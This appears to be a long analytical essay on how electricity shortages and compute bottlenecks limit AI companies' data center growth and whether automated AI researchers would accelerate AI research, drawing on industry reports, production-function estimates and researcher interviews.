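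The heads of Nvidia and Broadcom, which both design AI chips, have recently described power as harder to arrange than chips or memory, but they have an interest in telling investors that their own products are not the problem. Nvidia's financial commitment to one power and data center developer is more persuasive. According to Bryant, Nvidia is providing a $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's lease payments to SB Energy, which has 8.8 gigawatts of contracted projects. SB Energy has started building only a very small part of this and has no data center in operation. Nvidia would have little reason to take on that risk if it could sell all its future chips to customers who already had power.

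### Late sites, small sites and private generators

Large sites are running late for several reasons. A 1.3-gigawatt site that Oracle is developing in Wisconsin may not have full power until October 2028, or spring 2029 in the worst case, because regulators restarted the approval of its transmission line. A dispute over gas pipeline permits is delaying an Oracle project in New Mexico. Bryant cites data showing that developers have yet to break ground on half of the large projects announced in 2026, and that newcomers to the business are leading the projects behind nearly half of the US capacity in development.

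Some of these numbers reflect optimistic plans more than delays. A project announced in the spring may never have been due to start by autumn. Sergent reports that developers have canceled 45 of the more than 3,000 data centers on Cleanview's list and given no completion date for about 450. AI companies also hold nearly $350 billion of assets that are not yet in service, but this presumably includes half-finished buildings as well as idle chips.

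In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts. According to a CNBC report summarized in 李's *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”！AI算力争夺转向20–30MW小型数据中心*, Anthropic was looking in Britain and the Nordic countries, OpenAI was looking in the Nordic countries, and both were holding talks in the United States. Uko's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (2026) connects the search to delays at gigawatt projects. OpenAI replied that different kinds of work need different infrastructure, and that it weighs timing along with cost and reliability.

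Small sites get power sooner because they can use connections that already exist. A developer quoted by Bisnow looks for 20 to 90 megawatts at former factories, steelworks and refineries. Utilities can also approve a small new connection more easily than the requests for hundreds or thousands of megawatts that are overwhelming them.

These sites suit automated researchers particularly well because a company can divide inference among separate buildings, while a large training run needs many chips working closely together. At the cautious rate of 1 to 3 kilowatt-hours per workday, one 25-megawatt site could run 200,000 to 600,000 human-equivalent workers. At 20 kilowatt-hours, it could run 30,000, still about the size of the whole human workforce behind recent AI progress.

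Anthropic has also bought 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators for its data centres, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). It signed the deal in late September with OnePWR, a Texas power supplier that had ordered the generators from Caterpillar about two years earlier and needed money to complete the purchase. Anthropic had first planned to buy electricity from OnePWR, but took over the orders instead. The Financial Times relied on one person with knowledge of the deal, and nobody has said publicly where the generators will go.

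Anthropic shortened its wait for gas turbine generators by taking over orders that were already in the queue. The wait for new orders is six years, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal*. The deal works out to $2 per watt, including installation, compared with about $37 per watt for the GB300 systems that the generators might run. For a company with chips on the way, that is a small price to avoid leaving them idle.

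Many other developers plan to generate their own power. Better Data Center Project, which campaigns on data center pollution, counted 177 gigawatts of planned gas generation at US data centers. That is about nine times what Morgan Stanley expects from turbines and engines by 2028, so most of the planned capacity will arrive after that or not at all. Some plans are probably duplicates, since a developer may pursue several sites and build on only one. The total suggests that many developers doubt the grid will serve them in time, but it is weaker evidence of how much power they will have.

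### A delay or a ceiling

In a fast-growing industry, a 34% gap can amount to a short delay. If developers' needs double every year, the delay is about seven months, the time it takes those needs to grow from 62 gigawatts to 94. If their needs grow by half each year, the delay is about a year. An AI company would notice either delay, but its number of automated researchers would keep growing.

This holds only if the power supply grows as fast as the need. Suppose the need doubles each year while supply grows by 50%. Supply would then cover 66% of the need at first, 49% a year later and 37% the year after that. If this continued, electricity would determine how fast AI could grow.

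Most of the known obstacles limit how fast companies can add power, not how much they could eventually add. Morgan Stanley reported in June 2026 that delivery took an average of 128 weeks for large transformers and 144 weeks for generator transformers, compared with 12 to 16 weeks before the pandemic. Factories can make more transformers, but not within a few months. The shortage of skilled workers may last longer. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimates that the current workforce can install only 10 to 20 gigawatts of gas generation a year, and that the United States will need over 140,000 more skilled workers by 2030.

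*What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but has trouble delivering it to them. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, fits this description. In 2025, The Information reported that the site could grow to as many as 20 buildings, but that the Texas grid could power only eight of them until new transmission lines were ready, which would take several years. OpenAI can get around Abilene's limit by putting the other buildings elsewhere, but this would take time and might mean giving up a single very large cluster.

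Local politics could turn delays into lasting limits. Fourteen state legislatures were considering some kind of pause on data centers in June 2026. Companies can move to other states or abroad, and Morgan Stanley has lowered its forecast of the US share of the world's AI computing from 60% to 55%. But slow permits in Europe and political risk in the Middle East limit how much can move abroad.

Chips may become the tighter limit again later. AI 2027 expects the growth in chip production to slow from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year after 2027. Until then, AI chips can take over production lines that now make other advanced chips. Once AI chips use a large share of those lines, their production can grow only as fast as TSMC builds new ones. With the forecast's rates for chip design and efficiency, the power needed by each year's new chips would then grow about 1.4 times a year instead of 1.8,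 and utilities and developers would be much more likely to catch up. Electricity would be the tighter limit until about 2028 and chips afterward, the reverse of the order in the article on digital employees.

This reversal is uncertain, because it depends on how quickly TSMC and its competitors expand. They could add more factories than AI 2027 assumed in 2025, especially now that AI companies are committing hundreds of billions of dollars to future computing. But expanding either chip production or power supply requires large construction projects that take years, so neither is likely to stay far behind the other for long.

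### One company's needs and the industry's

A national shortage doesn't have to restrict the richest buyers. *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that both companies discussed renting space at a planned West Virginia campus before Anthropic got the first building. Anthropic will pay $45 billion for the building's 460 megawatts. If each AI worker uses 1 to 3 kilowatt-hours per workday, the building could run 4 to 11 million of them. At 20 kilowatt-hours each, it could run about 550,000.

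Anthropic has also turned to competitors with spare computing capacity. It rents from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month and was in early talks with Meta in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026). These data centers already have chips installed, so renting them relieves a shortage of either chips or electricity.

In *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AI laboratories would pay very high premiums for power and chips, but that Amazon would not push out longstanding customers to make room for them. Amazon had already sold all of its capacity for 2026, most of it for 2027 and a large part for 2028.

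The leading companies also compete with one another for power. If OpenAI and Anthropic each grow from 5 or 6 gigawatts to about 10 in 2027, together they will need roughly 9 gigawatts more. Morgan Stanley's figures imply that about 21 gigawatts of power a year will be available to US data centers from 2026 to 2028, so the two companies would take about two-fifths of an average year's supply if they built everything in the United States. One company can outbid the others for the power it needs, but if Google, Meta and SpaceXAI also grew by similar amounts there, the five together would need more than the whole supply.

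### Ways around a power shortage

A company that can't get more power can try to get more work from the power it has. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, suggests replacing the old chips in existing data centers with Nvidia's newest ones. The GB300 can do up to 15 times as much agent work per megawatt as the H200, so replacing H200s with GB300s could greatly increase the number of automated researchers a site can run.

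But the company would have to get the new chips first. Each needs 2.17 kilowatts, so a 100-megawatt site holds about 46,000 of them, which would cost nearly $4 billion. The building might also need new cooling. And every company short of power would want the same chips. Morgan Stanley expects scarce power to favor Nvidia's chips, which it estimates produce more tokens per gigawatt than other companies' custom chips. A power shortage would therefore increase demand for the best chips and put more pressure on supplies of packaging and memory.

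Rental prices suggest that few companies are replacing old chips yet. A Goldman Sachs trader quoted by 龙 observed in October 2026 that even the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, still brought in considerable rent. If electricity were scarce and new chips were plentiful, owners would have good reason to scrap their A100s and use the power for newer chips. Long rental contracts and the difficulty of rebuilding a data hall may explain some of the delay, but a shortage of new chips probably explains some of it too.

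Moving power from customers to research is quicker, because it doesn't depend on a delivery or a grid connection. If a 5-gigawatt company moved a tenth of its power from customers to automated researchers, the 500 megawatts would run 4 to 12 million workers at 1 to 3 kilowatt-hours per workday, or 600,000 at 20 kilowatt-hours. The company would lose those customers' revenue, making it harder to pay for the next site.

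If a company expanded its experiments along with its AI researchers, the power it took from customers would run far fewer researchers. Suppose it moved 1.5 gigawatts, roughly everything it uses for customers, and divided it between experiments and researchers in AI 2027's proportions. Only 220 megawatts would go to running researchers, enough for 1.8 to 5.3 million of them, or about 260,000 at the highest rate. The other 1.28 gigawatts would go to experiments, and the largest of those need many chips in one place, so the company couldn't spread them over 25-megawatt sites. A power shortage would therefore restrict large experiments long before it restricted the number of AI researchers.

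## Whether more researchers would speed research: models and interviews

A company with enough power to run more AI researchers may still gain nothing by adding them. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a chip that is running a researcher can't also run an experiment. Beyond some number of researchers, each additional one contributes ideas that are worth less than the experiments it displaces.

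Better software eases this trade-off but doesn't remove it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the supply of AI labor as the computing power devoted to research multiplied by the efficiency of the software. At any given efficiency, a company can add AI researchers only by using more chips to run them.

### Thinking and experiments as two inputs

Economists analyze this kind of choice with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard one to AI research. Its inputs are experiment compute and thinking, whether by people or by AI:

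**research effort = [w × experiments^ρ + (1 − w) × thinking^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

The weight w is a number between 0 and 1. The important term is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is well above 1, a company short of chips can make up for it by thinking harder. If σ is below 1, extra thinking soon stops helping unless experiments grow too. At 0, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and the scarcer one determines the result. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes experiments^w × thinking^(1 − w), known as the Cobb-Douglas form.)

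Research effort then determines how fast software improves:

**rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × effort^λ**

Here θ is a constant, A is the present quality of the software, and φ reflects whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort speeds progress by only 41%.

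Suppose a company has 1,000 megawatts for research and uses 100 to run AI researchers and 900 to run experiments. These numbers are invented. The example measures both inputs relative to their starting levels and gives them equal weight. The table shows how research effort, which starts at 1, changes as the company moves power from experiments to researchers.

| Elasticity (σ) | 200 MW researchers, 800 MW experiments | 500 MW each | 900 MW researchers, 100 MW experiments | Researchers' share at which effort peaks |
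|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.40 | 2.35 | 3.23 | 97% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 34% |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 10% |

Doubling the number of researchers takes only a ninth of the experiments' power, so it helps in every case except the last. Larger shifts of power to researchers greatly increase research effort if the two inputs substitute well for each other, and greatly reduce it if they don't. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 and with 900 megawatts of experiments, even an unlimited number of researchers who used no power could raise effort only about fivefold.

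### Opposite estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies. Their data start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek, and end in 2024 for all four. The regressions use 27 yearly observations, although the listed years add up to only 25. For each year, Whitfill and Wu compared a company's research computing per employee with the price of labor relative to computing. If companies buy much more computing per employee when computing gets cheaper relative to labor, the two are good substitutes.

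They found this when they measured experiments by the amount of computation. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

The result reversed when they counted experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. As those runs grew, the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests that people could not replace experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

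The two estimates differ because they define an experiment differently. The higher estimate applies if tests on small models stay equally informative even when the best models get larger, and the lower one applies if useful tests must grow along with the best models.

The data can't settle this, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training computing on both sides of that regression, which probably explains much of its very close fit.

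The higher estimate is also fragile. It fell to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with a different method of calculating the price of computing. The paper describes the results of all its checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and the original estimate is above it.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an argument by Epoch AI that uses Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI argues that an elasticity that low in AI research would be enough to make a software-driven acceleration die out.

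It is doubtful that any of these estimates applies to a company with millions of AI researchers. They come from factories, or from AI companies with at most thousands of researchers, and a formula that fits modest changes may fail when the amount of thinking increases a thousandfold. The formula also implies something odd about the past. Since 2012, the computing available for AI experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude, and the labor by perhaps three or four. If the two had been strong complements and in balance at the start, labor would now be much scarcer than computing, and companies would mainly need more researchers. The obvious explanation is that experiments had to get bigger, which is also the assumption behind the lower estimate.

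### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine the same starting point as in Forethought's software scenario, in which a company has 30 copies of each employee thinking 30 times as fast, and so 900 times as much thinking. Computing for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate. The copies would have their own additional chips, so this setup leaves out the competition for power between researchers and experiments.

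The interviewees first chose a past project that had lasted at least a month and estimated how much faster it would have gone. They then estimated how long it would take to make 3, 10 or 30 years of normal progress. Finally, the interviewers asked about particular gains, such as experiments without bugs. The overall pace in the table is converted from the interviewees' answers in years.

| Researcher | One project | Overall pace | Experiments without bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
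|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5 to 3× | 30% faster | 15% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | 2 to 10× | 3.3× | 1.5 to 2× | Less than fixing bugs | More than fixing bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11×, perhaps much more | 20× | 2 to 5× | 2 to 4× | 10× |
| 4 | 10× | 2.5 to 10× | 2 to 5× | 2 to 5× | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 to 10× | 5% faster | 10 to 15% faster | 15 to 20% faster |

Most interviewees named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. Faster thinking can shorten the design, coding and analysis of an experiment, but not the time the chips need to run it. One interviewee said experiments were already queuing for chips, so more ideas would only lengthen the queue. Another listed many parts of a model that researchers could improve, but said testing each change would still require computing power.

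Forethought summarizes the overall speedup as 2 to 20 times, which is small for 900 times as much thinking. The production function gives about 4.5 times, within that range, if the elasticity is 0.7, the weights are equal and there is no penalty for duplication. The agreement is only suggestive, because different weights would change the 4.5 considerably.

Five people are also a very small sample. The interviewers found them through their own professional networks and thought they best represented researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, when nobody had worked with agents that could do hours of research engineering. Even in this small group, the interviewees disagreed by a factor of more than ten about the overall pace, mostly because they disagreed about how much good thinking could reduce the need for experiments.

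### Getting more from each experiment

Small experiments are the most promising way around the constraint. They are often limited mainly by the time a person needs to write the code, so AI researchers could run many more of them on little power. In Whitfill and Wu's formula for large experiments, a company that can predict a large model's behavior from a test a thousandth of its size can run a thousand times as many useful tests. A fixed ratio doesn't affect σ, but if AI researchers learned to predict from ever smaller tests, the supply of useful experiments would grow without more chips.

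It is unclear how far researchers can rely on small experiments, since some methods work only in large models. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which helps GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that tested it only on small models could have discarded a very useful method. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed for this reason. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and more research could plausibly improve the method. But the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosive acceleration if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

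AI researchers could also choose experiments better. One interviewee thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, so a company that could recognize them in advance would learn much more from the same chips. Copies could watch every run, stop failures early and read all the earlier results. Skeptical interviewees replied that good researchers already choose well, that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose, and that companies remove most bugs at small scale before a large run. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems are already better than experts, in some situations, at predicting which ideas will work.

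Some work needs few experiments, and interviewees mentioned better prompts, the software around a model, and fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model with relatively little computing. One suggested that most of the copies should write training data for the next model. Inference would then be a way to improve models, and a company that did this on a large scale could use a great deal of power to run the copies.

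### When an extra copy is worth its chips

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, written in early 2025, argues that a company should run no AI researchers until their ideas are better than those of its best people. Chips are scarce and the best people already have long lists of ideas to test, so an AI researcher with equally good ideas would only take chips from those tests. The same logic limits human hiring, because each new researcher takes experiments away from someone who may be better.

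As evidence that chips are the limit, the magazine quotes Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, who guessed that its Gemini program would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". If that relation held generally, each 1% increase in computing would speed progress by about 0.7%. The article adds that experiment chips cost billions of dollars and researchers far less, so a sensible company hires until it has more good ideas than it has the chips to test.

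But the conclusion that a company should run no copies depends on copies being expensive and contributing only ideas. At the illustrative chip price used earlier, a $3,000 experiment uses about 1,100 kilowatt-hours, enough for 370 to 1,100 workdays of AI labor at the cautious rate of 1 to 3 kilowatt-hours a day, or 55 workdays at 20. A copy that spent a day checking the code for each experiment, at 3 kilowatt-hours a day, would save electricity if it prevented more than one in 370 such experiments from being wasted, even if it had no original ideas. Inference Magazine accepts that low running costs, or a superhuman ability to predict results, would overturn its view.

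The argument still holds for the last copy a company adds. A thousand copies may find nearly all the bugs that ten thousand would, so the company would need another reason to use chips on the remaining nine thousand. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with ordinary production. A second factory doubles output by repeating what the first does, but a second team that makes the same discovery adds almost nothing. Coordination also takes effort. One of Forethought's interviewees feared that large numbers of AI workers would spend their time reviewing one another's code.

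For this reason, making researchers faster helps more than adding researchers. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that ten researchers accomplish less than one researcher working ten times as fast. The faster copy can build on its own results, while ten copies have to divide the problem. This may justify some of the extra energy that fast copies use, but they still have to wait for their experiments.

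### Evidence from Anthropic in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was already speeding up the company's research. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the current acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

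This evidence counts against the strictest version of the compute argument, in which extra thinking achieves nothing, but it is weaker evidence about the size of the effect. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how it separated AI's contribution from that of experiments.

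Cotra used a model with two inputs, labor and experiments, to estimate how much more research labor it would take to double the pace of progress. Software is only one source of progress, so software research would have to go two to three times as fast. If the two inputs matter equally and experiments don't increase, labor has to grow by the square of that speedup, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic's staff report a speedup of about 12 times.

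Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that experiments would not have stayed constant. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli assumes software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. Ten times as much labor then speeds progress 3.5 times if computing stays the same, and 10 times if computing grows in proportion. A company whose researchers became faster would therefore have a strong reason to buy them more computing. Allowing for this reduces the share of the acceleration attributed to AI to less than half. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in computing for experiments.

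EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research and development took about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute in one week of July. If the 12% is the agents' own inference, and R&D had two-thirds of a three-gigawatt fleet, the agents drew about 240 megawatts. At 1 to 3 kilowatt-hours per workday, that would be enough for 2 to 6 million workers, but a few thousand researchers working ten times as fast do the work of only tens of thousands. Either the 12% includes AI-led experiments, or a day of research takes far more electricity than a day of coding, or most of the agents add very little.

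Tadepalli's exponents would also justify using 55% of R&D power for researchers if AI did all the research labor and ran on the same chips as the experiments. Anthropic's 12% is far below that, and so is AI 2027's split of 6% for researchers and 35% for experiments. The difference suggests that companies and forecasters expect less from additional copies than the exponents imply, although Anthropic's share may also be low because people still do much of its research.

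Other work from 2026 doesn't settle whether more researchers would speed research. Chan and colleagues calculate that one developer's computing could support at least millions of AI workers as capable as top human researchers. They also calculate that progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation, assuming no other bottleneck appears. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat experiment compute and the inference that runs AI researchers as separate inputs, either of which could be the bottleneck. They estimate that each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity by 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself, and that the actual figure has been about 9%, though rising. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the division of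 computing among its different uses in research to later work. Nobody yet has a good model of that division, which matters more for electricity than any other choice.

### Power follows the experiments

If experiments limit research, the number of AI researchers is a poor guide to how much electricity a company will want. AI 2027 gives each employee 240 H100-hours of experiments per day in 2024. Those experiments take about 264 kilowatt-hours, around a hundred times or more what an AI worker needs for a day of thinking at the cautious rate. Giving a million automated workers the same allowance would take 11 gigawatts, while running the workers themselves would take 42 to 125 megawatts. A 5-gigawatt company that used 35% of its power for experiments could give that allowance to only about 160,000 workers.

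Better agents may need fewer experiments per workday, and newer chips would run the same experiments with less power. But the allowance in 2024 may have been higher than AI 2027 assumed.

The elasticity also determines what happens when AI researchers become more efficient. In the table below, the energy per workday falls from 1 kilowatt-hour to 0.1, while experiments need as much power as before. The 1,000-megawatt company from the earlier example always chooses the best split of its power.

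| Elasticity (σ) | Running power at 1 kWh | Running power at 0.1 kWh | Workers at 1 kWh | Workers at 0.1 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 970 MW | 999 MW | 23 million | 240 million |
| 1 | 500 MW | 500 MW | 12 million | 120 million |
| 0.7 | 340 MW | 210 MW | 8 million | 49 million |
| 0 | 100 MW | 11 MW | 2.4 million | 2.6 million |

If AI researchers come to need a tenth as much electricity and thinking can replace experiments, the company shifts power from experiments to researchers, and the number of researchers grows more than tenfold. If thinking can't replace experiments, the company uses most of the saved power to run more experiments. At an elasticity of substitution of zero, the number of researchers worth running grows by only a tenth. If better software also cut the electricity needed for each experiment to a tenth, the split of power wouldn't change, and the company could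 run ten times as many researchers and experiments.

The company does not need less total power in any of these cases, because it can always use more for experiments. Its largest experiments may become scarcer as it grows. Training computation for the best models has been growing fivefold a year, while OpenAI's total computing has grown about fourfold a year. If a company gives experiments a fixed share of its chips and useful tests must match the size of its best models, it can run about a fifth fewer such tests each year. Cunningham and colleagues list power among the things that may slow the growth of computing, which would make large experiments even scarcer.
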